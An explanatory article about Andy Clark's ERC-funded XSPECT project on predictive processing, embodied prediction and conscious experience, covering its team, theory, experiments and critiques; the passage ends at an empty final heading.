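# Expecting Ourselves: Andy Clark's research project on prediction and conscious experience

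## The grant, the people and the theory they started from

Expecting Ourselves: Embodied Prediction and the Construction of Conscious Experience (XSPECT) was a research project in philosophy and cognitive science that ran from 2017 to 2021. The philosopher Andy Clark led it, first at the University of Edinburgh and then at the University of Sussex. The project started from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives and acts by predicting its sensory input and correcting the errors. Its aim was to find out whether this theory could help explain why people have conscious experiences at all, and why they are aware of themselves as individuals with plans and a history.

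Clark guessed that the predictions that matter most to conscious experience are the ones a creature makes about itself. A brain that predicts the outside world also has to predict its own body's hunger, arousal and upcoming actions. The project aimed to explore whether layers of such self-prediction could explain much of what people find baffling about consciousness, according to *Unravelling the mystery of conscious experience*, its page in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The project's title refers to this self-prediction. Daniel Dennett, the American philosopher of mind, suggested the phrase "expecting ourselves" and let the team use it, Clark (2017) wrote in *Expecting Ourselves*, a statement for the British Academy that marked the launch.

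The European Research Council, the European Union's funder of basic research, funded the project through an Advanced Grant (no. 692739). Clark described these awards as meant for "high-risk, high-reward" projects and thought consciousness qualified on both counts. Aarhus University's *Andreas Roepstorff involved in ERC Advanced Grant, hosted by University of Edinburgh* puts the support at €1.4 million for 48 months from 1 January 2017. Disconzi's *Expecting Ourselves*, a web copy of the European Commission's open data, gives the exact figure as €1,391,134, with €757,447 for Sussex and €633,687 for Edinburgh. Work began at Edinburgh, but by June 2019 Clark was a professor at Sussex, and the official record now lists Sussex as the host. The project was originally due to end on 31 December 2020, but its last reporting period ran to 30 September 2021.

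### The team and what it produced

Before the project, Clark had long been interested in how thinking depends on the body and its surroundings as well as on the brain. The University of Sussex's *Andy Clark* lists among his books *Being There: Putting Brain, Body, and World Together Again* (1997) and *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), which is about predictive processing.

The psychologist David Carmel led the experimental side. Kathryn Nave, one of two doctoral students, worked with him and others on experiments to test how prediction relates to conscious awareness, according to her Edinburgh profile, *Kathryn Nave*. She also compared predictive processing with the account of visual experience given by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and later asked whether the theory can capture what is distinctive about living things. The other student, George Deane, worked on the sense of self.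 His thesis, *The Shape of Subjectivity* (Deane, 2021), looks at how that sense arises and how people lose it in psychedelic experiences, meditation, and depersonalisation disorder, in which people feel detached from themselves.

Sam Wilkinson, the postdoctoral fellow, wrote about trauma, imagination and perceptual presence (the sense that what one sees is really there). Deane's acknowledgements list Mark Miller as a team member, though Clark's launch statement does not mention him. Miller worked mainly on emotion and its disorders, and wrote papers on depression and addiction with Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld.

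Several outside researchers were involved from the start. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, was the partner for the work on bodily sensation, and some of the experiments were to take place at his centre. Karl Friston of University College London and Andreas Roepstorff of Aarhus University joined for the work on self-awareness. Friston had devised much of the mathematics behind the theory. Aarhus University also names the Glasgow neuroscientist Lars Muckli as a collaborator.

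By the end of the project, the team had published 46 papers and had ten more accepted, conditionally accepted or under review, according to the final report, CORDIS's *Expecting Ourselves*. The report also lists three workshops, an international conference and 150 talks and public lectures. An edited collection, *Phenomenal Expectations*, was still forthcoming, as was Clark's book for general readers, *The Experience Machine*, which came out in 2023. The team also began a dialogue with Google DeepMind. Marta Garnelo, a researcher there, took part in the first workshop, and Clark gave talks at Google's London headquarters in 2017 and 2019.

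The official publication list, CORDIS's *Expecting Ourselves*, has 45 entries, and Carmel co-wrote 11 of them. Four of the 11 concern how people control emotional distraction, in most cases when a reward is at stake. Others cover threat learning, understanding language without awareness, and images and sounds that flip between two interpretations. The 11 papers are about attention, emotion and awareness, and some bear on consciousness, but most of their titles have no obvious connection with a predictive theory of experience. The team was also still writing up the experiments from its first sub-project when it filed the final report. The published case for the project's central idea therefore rests mostly on the philosophical and theoretical papers.

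### How predictive processing works

According to predictive processing, the brain predicts what its senses will deliver before the signal arrives, then uses the signal mainly to correct the prediction. This differs from a common picture of perception, in which the brain passively receives impressions from the senses.

The guesses come from a generative model, the brain's stored knowledge of how causes in the world and body produce sensory signals. Clark (2019), in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, contrasts this with a discriminative model, which only sorts patterns into kinds, such as cats and dogs. A generative model can produce cat-like patterns itself. A brain with such a model recognises a cat by working out what signals a cat would cause and comparing them with the signals that arrive. Perceiving and imagining therefore draw on the same resources, since the brain can also generate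 those signals from the top down when no cat is there.

The model has many levels. Higher regions of the cortex send predictions to lower ones nearer the senses, so a guess about the whole scene narrows the guesses about its parts. In Deane's example, people take the same ambiguous shape for a hairdryer when it appears in a bathroom and for a drill when it appears in a workshop.

At every level, the brain compares its prediction with the signal coming up from below. If the two match, little more needs to happen. If they differ, the difference, called a prediction error, passes upwards and the higher level revises its prediction. This repeats until the levels roughly agree. On this account, a person consciously perceives the set of predictions that currently fits best across the whole hierarchy, though the process of making them is unconscious.

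How far should an error change the guess? That depends on how reliable the signal is. A glimpse through fog should count for less than a clear view at noon. Predictive processing handles this with precision, the estimated reliability of a signal or prediction, which is the inverse of its variance: the less a signal scatters around the true value, the higher its precision. In the simplest case, where the uncertainty on both sides follows a bell curve, the brain's best new estimate is an average weighted by precision:

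new estimate = (prior precision × prior estimate + signal precision × signal) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

The "prior" is what the brain expected before the signal came in. Suppose it expected a value of 10, with a precision of 4, and the senses report 20, with a precision of 1. The new estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 20) ÷ 5 = 12. The error was 10, but the estimate moves only a fifth of the way towards the signal, because the brain gives its expectation four times as much weight. If the signal's precision were 16 instead, the new estimate would be (4 × 10 + 16 × 20) ÷ 20 = 18, and the same error would move it four fifths of the way.

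Where the estimate falls between the prior and the signal depends only on the ratio of their precisions. If the signal stays at a precision of 1 and the prior drops from 4 to 0.25, the answer is again 18. But the brain is much less sure of it, because the precision of the result is the sum of the two, which is now 1.25 instead of 20. In *Expecting Ourselves*, an earlier post on The Brains Blog about *Surfing Uncertainty*, Clark uses this balance to explain how people can see faces in clouds on demand. The brain gives less weight to some of the sensory errors, which amounts to giving more weight to its own prediction of a face, and a face appears although little in the cloud is face-like. Clark suggests that the brain adjusts these weights in more than one way, including slow changes in the chemical messenger dopamine and faster synchrony between groups of neurons.

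Over months and years, prediction errors also reshape the generative model itself, by the same process that corrects a guess from one moment to the next. Clark gives the example of grammar, which helps someone predict the next word in a sentence and which they can learn by repeatedly trying to make that prediction.

The brain can also remove errors by acting to make its predictions come true, instead of revising them. Clark credits Friston with this extension of the theory, which is called active inference. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of position and movement that a rising arm would produce. Because the arm is still hanging down, the prediction generates an error, which the body removes by lifting the arm. Active inference covers actions that gather information as well as actions that reach a goal. A chicken bobs its head to get information about depth that it could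 not get by holding still, and a person entering a dark room flips the light switch to see what to do next.

The theory now allows a creature to respond to every error in two opposite ways, by revising its expectation or by acting to fulfil it, which raises the obvious worry of when it should do each. Clark told a reader of the blog post that something the creature has already learnt will usually determine which response it prefers, or what mixture of the two. This answer is reasonable but loose, so anyone who wants to predict behaviour from the theory must first know a good deal about the particular creature's model.

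### Hearing what one expects

Clark illustrates the perceptual side of the theory with sine-wave speech, in which researchers reduce a recorded sentence to a bare pattern of whistling tones. Most people at first hear only beeps and whistles. After they hear the original recording, something like "The cat sat on the mat", they hear the sentence in the tones when these are played again. With enough practice, a listener can understand new examples without hearing the original first.

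The tones are the same both times, so the change must be in the listener. Clark attributes it to the listener having acquired the right top-down model. He thinks the expectation shapes the hearing itself, and rejects the idea that people still hear something fuzzy and fill in the words afterwards from memory. He argues that even hearing the tones as beeps takes a model, though a shallower one with no words in it, so the first hearing wasn't neutral. The demonstration is good evidence that knowledge changes what people hear, but much weaker evidence for predictive processing in particular, since the same result would follow from any theory in which stored knowledge feeds into perception.

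In the "White Christmas" experiment, Merckelbach and van de Ven (2001, *Another white christmas*) asked 44 undergraduates to listen to white noise, a steady hiss, and press a button whenever they believed they heard Bing Crosby's recording of the song. The researchers never played the song, but 14 students (32%) pressed the button at least once. In terms of the arithmetic above, Clark interprets this as a confident prior outweighing a signal with no song in it.

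Merckelbach and van de Ven were more cautious. The students who pressed the button scored higher on a questionnaire about hallucination-like experiences, but proneness to fantasy was a better predictor of who would press. The researchers took this to mean that the reports might reflect a general liking for odd items on a test more than anything the students had heard. The two groups did not differ in their sensitivity to social demands, which counts against the suspicion that the students who pressed were just being obliging. Still, a button press is a report, and the experiment cannot distinguish a student who heard Crosby from one who was merely willing to say so. Two thirds of the students never pressed, which a predictive account has to explain by differences in how strongly people expected the song or how much they trusted their hearing.

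### The three sub-projects

Deane points out in his thesis that even if this theory correctly describes how the brain settles on its best guess about the world, it does not yet explain why there is a subject who experiences anything. His proposal, like the project's, was to look for the missing part of the explanation in the body and in action.

The team divided the work accordingly. In the first sub-project, they asked how a creature's experience depends on the actions it is carrying out or preparing. In the second, they asked how much of the distinctive feel of experience comes from interoceptive predictions, which are about the body's internal state, such as heart rate and blood pressure. In the third, they asked how people come to be aware of themselves as agents and to reflect on their own experiences, and whether this happens when the brain's predictions begin to include the person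 doing the predicting. From there the team went on to the meta-problem of why people find consciousness so puzzling.

The philosopher Tad Zawidzki pointed out in a comment on Clark's blog post that people can make false predictions about themselves come true. People tend to drop a false belief about a distant object because it keeps producing errors. A man who thinks of himself as a good father and then fails to behave like one can also drop the belief, but he can instead change his behaviour and make the belief true. Clark agreed that this has the same structure as the two ways of removing an error.

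At the launch, Clark wrote that the team hoped to show that basic conscious experience emerges when, and only when, a predictive brain allows an embodied agent, informed about the state of its own body, to survey its opportunities for action. This is a much stronger aim than the official one, which was to shed light on much that is puzzling. The claim would make a certain kind of prediction both necessary and sufficient for experience, so a single clear case of one without the other would refute it.

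## How predictions about action and the body shape experience

Researchers can describe almost anything that regulates itself as a prediction machine. A bacterium that runs low on glucose breaks down its stores, which keeps it in the states it needs to survive. In Friston's free energy principle, the mathematical framework behind active inference, this amounts to reducing prediction error. Others have applied the principle to coupled pendulums, an oil drop suspended in water and the Watt governor, the spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Few people think a steam engine is conscious, so minimising prediction error can't be enough for conscious experience.

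*Expecting some Action* (Nave, Deane, Miller and Clark, 2022) starts from this problem and brings together the project's work on action and on the body. The paper points out that people also regulate themselves without awareness, as when they shiver or get through a morning routine on autopilot. Looking ahead isn't enough for awareness either, since some colonies of bacteria prepare for stress before it arrives.

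Friston suggested that conscious systems have generative models that reach far into the future and cover actions they could take but don't. This puts systems on a scale, with the bacterium near the bottom and a person who makes a sandwich in case they get hungry later much further up, but it doesn't establish where on the scale consciousness begins. Nave and colleagues are willing to consider that consciousness comes in degrees. They are more bothered that long-range planning seems relevant to thinking about oneself but not obviously necessary for just seeing an apple on a table.

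### How an agent scores its plans

An agent that is planning cannot check its predictions against sensations it has not had yet. In active inference, it instead gives each possible plan a score, called expected free energy, which is the average error it expects to build up if it follows that plan. It then picks the plan with the lowest score. The score has two parts:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

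A plan's pragmatic value is how well its expected outcome meets the agent's needs and preferences, and its epistemic value is how much it would reduce the agent's uncertainty.

Suppose a thirsty woman enters a dark kitchen to get a glass of water. Reaching for the glass at once has a pragmatic value of 2 and an epistemic value of 0, because it would tell her almost nothing about the room. Switching on the light first delays the drink, which lowers the pragmatic value to 1.5, but it shows her where things are, which has an epistemic value of 1. The totals are 2 and 2.5. Expected free energy is the negative of each total, so she switches on the light first because that plan has the lower expected free energy (−2.5 rather than −2). In daylight, switching on the light would show her nothing new, so that plan's total would be only 1.5 and she would reach for the glass straight away.

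Nave and colleagues think that minimising expected free energy is not enough for experience, because a system could do all this arithmetic and simply carry out the winning plan. In their view, it matters only if it helps a creature know what options it has for pursuing its goals. The set of options a creature knows it has is its action space, an idea Clark developed with the philosophers Dave Ward and Tom Roberts in 2011, before the project began. These options are things like "get a drink", and they don't specify the exact path of the hand.

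To know these options, and not just select one, the creature has to be able to run several simulated futures and compare them with what it wants. Nave and colleagues think it does this by finely adjusting the precision it assigns to different signals and predictions. This creates a gap between sensing and acting, which is sometimes visible when an animal pauses before its next move. They think a sea turtle may have such a gap and that a bacterium almost certainly does not.

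### What patient DF could and could not do

The main evidence for the action-space account comes from DF, a patient with damage to the ventral stream, the visual pathway for recognising shapes. DF was not visually aware of the size or shape of a slot in front of her, yet when asked to post a letter through it, she did so easily. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who studied her, used the case to argue that the brain has one visual system for conscious perception and another, unconscious one for guiding action. Their argument can make DF's ability to act sound unharmed.

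Nave and colleagues reply that she had lost much of it. She could not show the width of the slot with her hands, or turn a letter to match its angle unless she was posting it, and she did not post it unprompted. After a brief look at an object and a delay, she could not open her hand to the right size for it. A familiar setting helped, because at a dining table the metallic sheen of the cutlery could guide her. But in a 1996 experiment, David Carey and colleagues gave her objects that were all grey, without any context, and she often chose a grip that did not suit the object's use.

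DF could therefore guide an action once something else had determined which action to take. According to Nave and colleagues, she lacked immediate knowledge of what she could do in a new situation.

DF's case shows that the experience of shape and flexible planning can break down together, but not that they are the same thing. Her planning may have failed because it relied on an experience she no longer had, or both may have relied on information about shape that no longer got through. Nave and colleagues claim that the change in her visual experience, which they do not describe as a total loss, was inseparable from the damage to her planning, but a single patient whose injury affected both cannot establish that.

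### Why people see cups and not edges

The account also offers an explanation of why people experience the world at the level of detail they do. To find the edge of a cup, the visual system seems to compute "zero-crossings", which mark the places where brightness changes most sharply. People see a cup, rather than these computations or very abstract properties such as being an object of some kind.

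In 2020, the philosophers Francesco Marchi and Jakob Hohwy attributed this to the scale of human action. A person can grasp a cup but not a zero-crossing, and the bare idea of an object does not specify how to grip it. The brain needs predictions at the intermediate level to choose a movement that the body can carry out. Creatures that act on a different scale might therefore see the world at a different level of detail.

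In a paper of her own, Nave argued that this could not be the whole explanation. People who are busy watching something else in a scene often miss a person in a gorilla suit, even though the figure is big enough to act on. People who play action video games also get better at seeing faint contrasts, so the limits of human movement do not determine the finest detail a person can see. What people experience must also depend on what they want to control. The joint paper mentions a rival explanation in a footnote, that the intermediate level may just be an efficient way to encode a scene.

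According to CORDIS, the project's first sub-project found "unexpected opposing effects" of prediction in foveal vision, at the centre of gaze, and in peripheral vision. The final report gives no design or figures for this result, which the team had not yet written up, and searches have found no published paper on it. The finding cannot yet be used as evidence for or against the account. If the finding is right, a theory of how prediction shapes vision would have to explain why the effect reverses away from the centre of gaze.

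### How the body changes what stands out

If what people see depends on what they want to do, the theory also needs to explain where those wants come from. The philosopher Susan Hurley had criticised theories that explain the content of perception by the content of intentions but leave the intentions unexplained. Nave and colleagues answer this criticism by starting from allostasis, which means regulating the body by anticipating its needs and acting before they become urgent.

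They take blood sugar as their example. A person's body has a built-in expectation that blood sugar will stay between 70 and 100 mg/dL. With experience, the person learns that it tends to drop as one o'clock approaches, and then that a meal at noon prevents the drop, so they come to expect a meal at noon. If noon approaches and they are not eating, that expectation produces an error, and the things that would help remove it, such as the fridge, the tub of soup and the microwave, begin to stand out. When the same person is tired, the sofa and the television remote stand out instead. The person also learns that exactly how they open the fridge makes no difference, so all the possible arm movements merge into one option. On this account, bodily needs help determine what people notice and in how much detail.

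The project had studied this link between body and world from early on. In *Happily Entangled* (2017), Miller and Clark argued that information from the body and predictions from higher up in the brain continuously shape each other, so that a person perceives at once what is there and why it matters. In *Getting Warmer* (2019), Wilkinson, Deane, Nave and Clark extended the approach to emotion, which they treated as inseparable from perception and thought.

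A hungry turtle finds a patch of algae attractive, but may lose interest once it has eaten. In people, longer-term goals complicate this. Someone rushing to finish a paper may hardly notice the smell of hot food, and someone running from a bear should not focus much on a twisted ankle. A diner may be drawn to the dessert trolley despite a long-standing wish to eat less sugar. Nave and colleagues think that part of what it feels like to be ready to act comes from combining knowledge of what one can do with both immediate and longer-term motives.

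### Experiments with false heartbeats

If bodily predictions affect how people perceive the world, misleading people about their own bodies should change their perception. Psychologists had tried this long before the project. In a 1966 experiment, Stuart Valins had male students rate photographs of naked women while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The students found the women more attractive when the sounds suggested that their own heart rate had risen or fallen.

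In *Modulation of Emotional Appraisal by False Physiological Feedback during fMRI* (2007), Gray, Harrison and colleagues scanned 12 people's brains while they rated the emotional intensity of happy, angry and neutral faces on a four-point scale. The participants heard tones that they took to be their heartbeats. The tones sometimes matched their heartbeats, sometimes came half a beat late, and sometimes played at a false rate. When participants were resting, the false rate was 10% faster than their heart rate during a hand-grip exercise. During the exercise, it was 10% slower than their resting heart rate. Nobody reported noticing the switches.

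Participants rated neutral faces as more intense with false heartbeat feedback than with true feedback (p = 0.041), but the false feedback did not make happy or angry faces seem more intense. In the false condition, higher ratings of neutral faces were associated with more activity in the right anterior insula, a region involved in awareness of the body's internal state. The result fits a predictive account, in which an unexplained heartbeat should matter most when the face is ambiguous, but the effect was modest and the group was very small.

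The hand grip raised heart rate and blood pressure in a separate group of eight people, but it had no effect on how the scanned participants rated the faces. Gray and colleagues suggested that participants knew why their hearts were beating faster and so did not connect it with the faces. A predictive theorist could describe this as an expected change that leaves little error to explain, but both explanations came after the result.

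Clark and Miller later co-wrote a larger study of the same kind, *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* (Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025). It replaced the tones with a barely noticeable pulse on the wrist. The pulse ran 20% faster than the participant's heart, 20% slower, or at the heart's recent rate, and a fourth condition had no pulse. The condition changed every 20 seconds, after five faces, and each participant gave 320 ratings from very negative to very positive.

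Across the 40 people in the analysis, the fast and slow pulses had no average effect on the ratings (p = 0.274). Patchitt and colleagues then tested for drift within each 20-second block, because the ratings seemed to drift when they plotted the data. Participants rated negative faces as increasingly negative during a fast pulse, while their ratings of both positive and negative faces became milder during a slow one. Their heart rates did not change to match the pulse, which suggests that the pulse did not work by changing heart rate.

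There are good reasons to be cautious about the drift. The researchers looked for it only after the main test had failed, and it was small, with a face's position in the block explaining at most 5% of the variation in ratings. The biggest problem is that ratings of positive faces fell during the pulse set to the participant's own recent heart rate, which should have been the neutral comparison. They fell about as steeply as ratings of negative faces did during the fast pulse. Patchitt and colleagues attributed this to the pulses being out of time with the real heartbeats and concluded that the condition could not serve as a clean baseline. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the drift came from a simulated change in arousal and how much from the tapping on the wrist.

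### Mood as a measure of progress

Nave and colleagues also use prediction error to explain why some situations feel good and others bad. In their account, which draws on earlier work by several groups, feelings depend on how fast error is falling compared with how fast the person expected it to fall, rather than on how large the error is. Suppose someone's error stands at 10, in invented units, and they expect to bring it down to 8. If they get it down to 6, they feel good. If they only reach 9, they feel bad, even though they have made some progress. This could explain why people enjoy a sudden insight, and why they seek out puzzles they could easily avoid.

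Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld applied this idea to addiction in *Embodying Addiction* (2020). Normally, error falls faster than expected when a person is coping well with their surroundings. An addictive drug produces the same feeling when nothing has improved. The person learns to expect this feeling from the drug, and more and more of their surroundings stand out as chances to get or use it. Meanwhile, they become worse at dealing with the rest of their life, which makes the drug's false signal of progress even more attractive.

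This is a plausible explanation of why someone would keep taking a drug while their life gets worse. But reward-learning theories of addiction already contain a similar idea, in which the drug produces a false signal that things have gone better than expected. Miller and colleagues add the role of the person's surroundings. They conclude that addiction is a breakdown in how a person and their environment fit together, and that viewing it as a brain disease would miss this.

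### Does this explain experience or only its contents?

Clark (2019), in *Consciousness as generative entanglement*, argued that conscious experience arises from a mixture of predictions about the world, the body and one's own "reactive dispositions", meaning how one is inclined to respond. He called this mixing generative entanglement. When a hungry person looks at a bowl of soup, for example, the brain predicts how the bowl looks, the state of the stomach and the person's urge to pick up a spoon. Clark thought that the predictions about reactive dispositions were crucial, and that the whole mixture reveals a world that seems full of puzzling qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

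The joint paper turns this into a more detailed proposal. A creature whose model of the world is in constant two-way contact with the state of its body has what the authors call a very basic form of sentience. To have true conscious awareness, the creature needs a model that also extends over time and brings its goals and feelings to bear on the actions open to it.

Much of this concerns what people are conscious of. Marchi and Hohwy limited themselves to that question, asking which contents reach consciousness, assuming that a creature is conscious at all. Nave and colleagues go further and conclude that perceptual experience is "nothing other than" the process that connects current actions with goals and intentions. If that were so, this process would be enough for a creature to have experiences.

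It is difficult to see how the argument supports that conclusion. The authors say that information must be available to the creature itself, but admit that this sense of "available" is "elusive". They spell it out as the ability to simulate several plans and compare them, but a machine could do this, and a sceptic will ask why doing it should feel like anything. If they mean some richer kind of knowing, the account seems to assume the conscious subject it was supposed to explain.

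Some experiences also offer very little to do, such as looking up at a clear blue sky. Nave and colleagues could answer that their account covers mental actions too, since someone looking at the sky can still shift their attention. But attention can shift during almost any experience, so this answer makes the theory much harder to test.

Near the end of the paper, the authors ask whether their account explains consciousness itself, and answer "Probably not." They describe it as an engineering blueprint for a being that would say it encounters a range of opportunities and act as though it cared which ones it took. This falls well short of Clark's hope at the launch that the project would show when, and only when, basic experience emerges. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) have since been more optimistic about the underlying theory. In *A beautiful loop*, they set out three conditions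 which they think imply that active inference can model consciousness.

Nave and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who believes there is a hard problem of consciousness will think their blueprint leaves all the difficult work undone. They expect it to be more useful to sceptics such as Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, who want to explain why creatures behave as if they had a special inner quality.

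## How the brain predicts itself, and why experience seems mysterious

A creature that only reacts to the present has little reason to represent itself, because what it senses next depends mostly on what is around it now. Once it plans further ahead, it has more reason to do so, because what it will sense in a month depends on what it does in the meantime, and that depends on what sort of creature it is.

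To predict well whether his house plant will still be alive in a month, a man must also predict his own behavior. Suppose the plant has a 90% chance of surviving if he keeps watering it and a 10% chance if he does not. If he is 80% likely to keep watering it, the plant's overall chance is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. If he is forgetful and only 30% likely to, the chance is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%.

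Clark argued in 2019 that if an agent's model is deep enough, the agent itself appears in it as a latent variable, a hidden cause of sensory signals just as cats and tables are. To work out what a creature like it might do to reduce future prediction error, the agent has to include itself among the causes of what it will sense. He thinks this is part of what makes people distinct selves with projects they can reflect on. But a robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its position and battery also has a simple self-model of this kind, and few people would call it conscious.

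### Confidence in one's own plans

Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, argued that consciousness also depends on "subjective valuation", a creature's running estimate of how reliably its actions bring about the outcomes it needs.

This is different from scoring the plans themselves. An agent gives each plan an expected free energy, but it also has to decide how far to trust those scores, and active inference treats this trust as another kind of precision. In the usual mathematics, the chance of choosing a plan is proportional to:

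e^(−precision × expected free energy)

In the earlier example of the thirsty woman in a dark kitchen, switching on the light scored −2.5 and reaching straight for the glass scored −2. If the precision is 10, she has a 99% chance of switching on the light first. The chance falls to 62% if the precision is 1, and to 51% if it is 0.1. The scores are the same each time, but at very low precision the difference between them barely affects her choice.

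Deane thinks the brain makes this estimate at many levels at once. Someone tipping a watering can has expectations about how the water will flow in the next second and what shape the plant will be in after a few weeks. At the highest level, the brain estimates whether the person can generally get what they need. A pianist who is making no progress on a difficult piece feels bad and may turn to something else, but still feels generally able to get things done. The estimate is subjective in that people can be more or less confident than they should be.

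To judge how much it controls, the brain also has to distinguish the sensations it causes from those it does not. It predicts the results of its own movements and dampens the sensations that match, which may be why people cannot tickle themselves. It attributes sensations that do not match to an outside cause. If a virtual hand in a headset moves differently from the wearer's real hand, the wearer feels less strongly that they are moving it.

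Deane uses this to explain depersonalisation disorder. In his view, the brain has inferred that it cannot control outcomes in any setting, so precision falls for every plan, nothing prompts action, and the world looks flat, as patients often describe it. Meditators learn something closer to the opposite. By repeatedly moving their attention from an itch back to their breath, they gain control over how much weight the itch gets. Patients with depersonalisation disorder are still conscious, which fits Deane's theory because their brains still estimate how much control they have, even though the estimate is that they have none.

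Deane argues that the confidence estimate feels like something because it relates every incoming signal to the creature's own prospects, which gives the signal a meaning for the creature. A sceptic could accept that the estimate does this and still see no reason why it should be felt. A case in which valuation remains after everything else about the self disappears would give Deane better evidence that valuation is basic to experience.

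### When the self disappears

Other philosophers have used psychedelic drug states as a test case against theories like Clark's. High doses, especially of 5-MeO-DMT, can cause ego-dissolution, in which people seem to lose all sense of self but still have vivid experiences. "There was no me," one user wrote. If such reports are accurate, people can be conscious without being conscious of themselves. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has distinguished six things that people mean by self-consciousness and argued that experience can occur without them. The drug states matter because they seem to lack all six. Milder cases tend to lack only some, so a theorist could still claim that experience needs at least one.

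Deane builds his reply on a model by Robin Carhart-Harris and Friston, in which psychedelics lower the precision of the brain's high-level expectations. Prediction errors that the lower levels would normally deal with then travel upwards, and the brain can no longer predict the results of the person's own actions and thoughts. Because the brain recognises what it causes by predicting it, it stops representing itself as a cause of anything, as happened on a smaller scale with the badly matched virtual hand.

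Strong feelings remain during ego-dissolution, however. Carhart-Harris and Friston describe complete ego-dissolution as blissful and incomplete ego-dissolution as frightening. Deane attributes the bliss to unmet needs and preferences losing their precision, so that they stop causing distress, and to the brain giving sensory input so much weight that it infers it is learning a great deal. He concludes that the valuation is still running but has reached an extreme result. If someone objects that this does not count as self-consciousness, he replies that in that case his theory never required self-consciousness.

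This reply leaves one clear way to refute the theory, which is to find an experience with no feeling in it. In one report that Deane quotes, a person recalled that "sensory input was not translated into needs, feelings, or acting". Deane uses the report to show that preferences had lost their influence, but if it is literally true, it also describes the kind of experience that his theory rules out. People write such reports from memory after the drug has worn off, so the reports are weak evidence for either side.

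Theorists of active inference disagree about how much consciousness depends on the self. In 2018, Friston asked whether self-consciousness is necessary for consciousness and answered yes. The theory he published with Laukkonen and Chandaria in 2025 requires a system's model of the world to contain the knowledge that it exists, but they distinguish this from self-consciousness, so ego-dissolution is less of a threat to their theory. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024), Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, including Friston, Seth and Hohwy, look for a minimal theory in existing models.

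### Animals and machines

Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger and Michael Herzog have argued that a theory of consciousness should determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious, and that predictive processing cannot do this. Deane answers that researchers should look at how an animal deals with the sensations it causes itself.

Deane thinks the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, is unlikely to be conscious. It suppresses reflexes that its own movements would otherwise set off, but only two layers of cells separate its sensory neurons from its motor neurons, and nothing suggests that it uses the signals that suppress them to choose between possible actions. When hungry, it moves faster and searches at random, whereas hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food before. Deane considers bats and young songbirds better candidates. Bats compare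 each call with its echo to work out an object's size, speed and position, and young songbirds keep adjusting their song to match a tutor's.

These abilities are good evidence that an animal keeps track of what it controls, but weaker evidence that it evaluates how well things are going. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that an animal can have one capacity without the other. Some spiders have complex perception but show little sign of varied motivation, while some gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs, may have varied motivation but simple perception. Deane accepts that the two vary independently but thinks that even controlling a movement involves a little valuation, because the animal compares its actual state with one it prefers.

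Deane intends his approach to apply to artificial systems too, though all the cases he works through are animals. A theory about estimates and precision doesn't rule out a conscious machine. But it would be hard to decide which outcomes a machine needs, because in animals the body largely determines this.

Clark discussed machines in 2019, in response to a debate between Dennett and the philosopher David Chalmers about superintelligence. He thought the systems they had in mind were too passive, since they learnt a set task from large amounts of data and had no body or world to act in. He preferred a system with the general goal of minimising the prediction error it expects as it physically interacts with the world. He thought a machine without interoception could still perceive and act, but would lack one important dimension of being a conscious human. That leaves open whether it would have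 some other kind of experience.

### How a brain could come to believe in qualia

None of this will satisfy someone who wants to know why a physical process comes with experience at all, a question Chalmers named the hard problem. The team also asked why people think there is such a problem.

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), Chalmers set out this question as a research programme. People say they cannot see how consciousness could be physical, or that something would remain unexplained even after science had described everything the brain does. These remarks are behaviour, so science should in principle be able to explain them by finding the mechanism that produces them. *Bayesing Qualia* (Clark, Friston and Wilkinson, 2019), which XSPECT funded, proposed one such mechanism.

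When a woman looks at a ripe tomato, her brain uses the light reaching her eyes to infer something about how the object looks, such as its redness, before concluding that it is a tomato. The brain makes this first inference at a middle level of the hierarchy and holds it with great certainty.

Clark and colleagues adapted this premise from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, Schwarz argued that the hard problem arises from a particular method of processing sensory input, and that anyone whose brain uses it will probably be puzzled by experience even in a purely physical world. A perceiver that keeps revising its beliefs benefits from a firm basis for revising them. Its brain can treat some propositions that track its sensory input as certain, and leave every claim about the outside world open to correction.

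Clark and colleagues think the brain's certainty is very high but not complete. In Bayesian reasoning, no later evidence can change a belief with a probability of 100%, so complete certainty would stop the levels of the brain from correcting each other. The person, however, reports being completely certain.

The next premise is that the woman can tell she might see the same redness without a tomato in front of her. A wax tomato would look the same, and so might a white ball under a red lamp. She is sure of the redness but less sure of the tomato, so the two begin to seem separate. If she can reflect on her own states, she may conclude that the redness is a special inner item that she knows better than anything outside her. It does not seem to be a fact about brain cells either, so she is puzzled about what it could be.

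Clark presented the same idea as a recipe for a puzzled robot. If a robot were very confident about how things looked, and could also work out how different the world behind those appearances might be, it might invent a hard problem. It might even be drawn to dualism, the view that the mind is something beyond the physical world.

In Dennett's example, people who see a cute baby feel an urge to coo over it and cuddle it, and they also expect to feel that urge. When the urge comes as expected, there is no error to correct, and the brain takes this as confirmation that it has detected a property of the baby, cuteness. In fact there are only the baby's proportions and the person's reactions to them. Clark thinks people make a similar mistake about experience in general. They notice a regular link between things in the world and their own responses, and they imagine qualia in between.

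The examples work slightly differently, since people place cuteness in the baby but the puzzled woman places redness in her mind. One could reconcile them by supposing that people first treat such properties as belonging to objects and later, when they realise how much depends on the perceiver, place them in the mind. The puzzlement would then come from reflection, which fits the claim in *Bayesing Qualia* that only advanced agents have it.

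### Is certainty enough to cause the puzzle?

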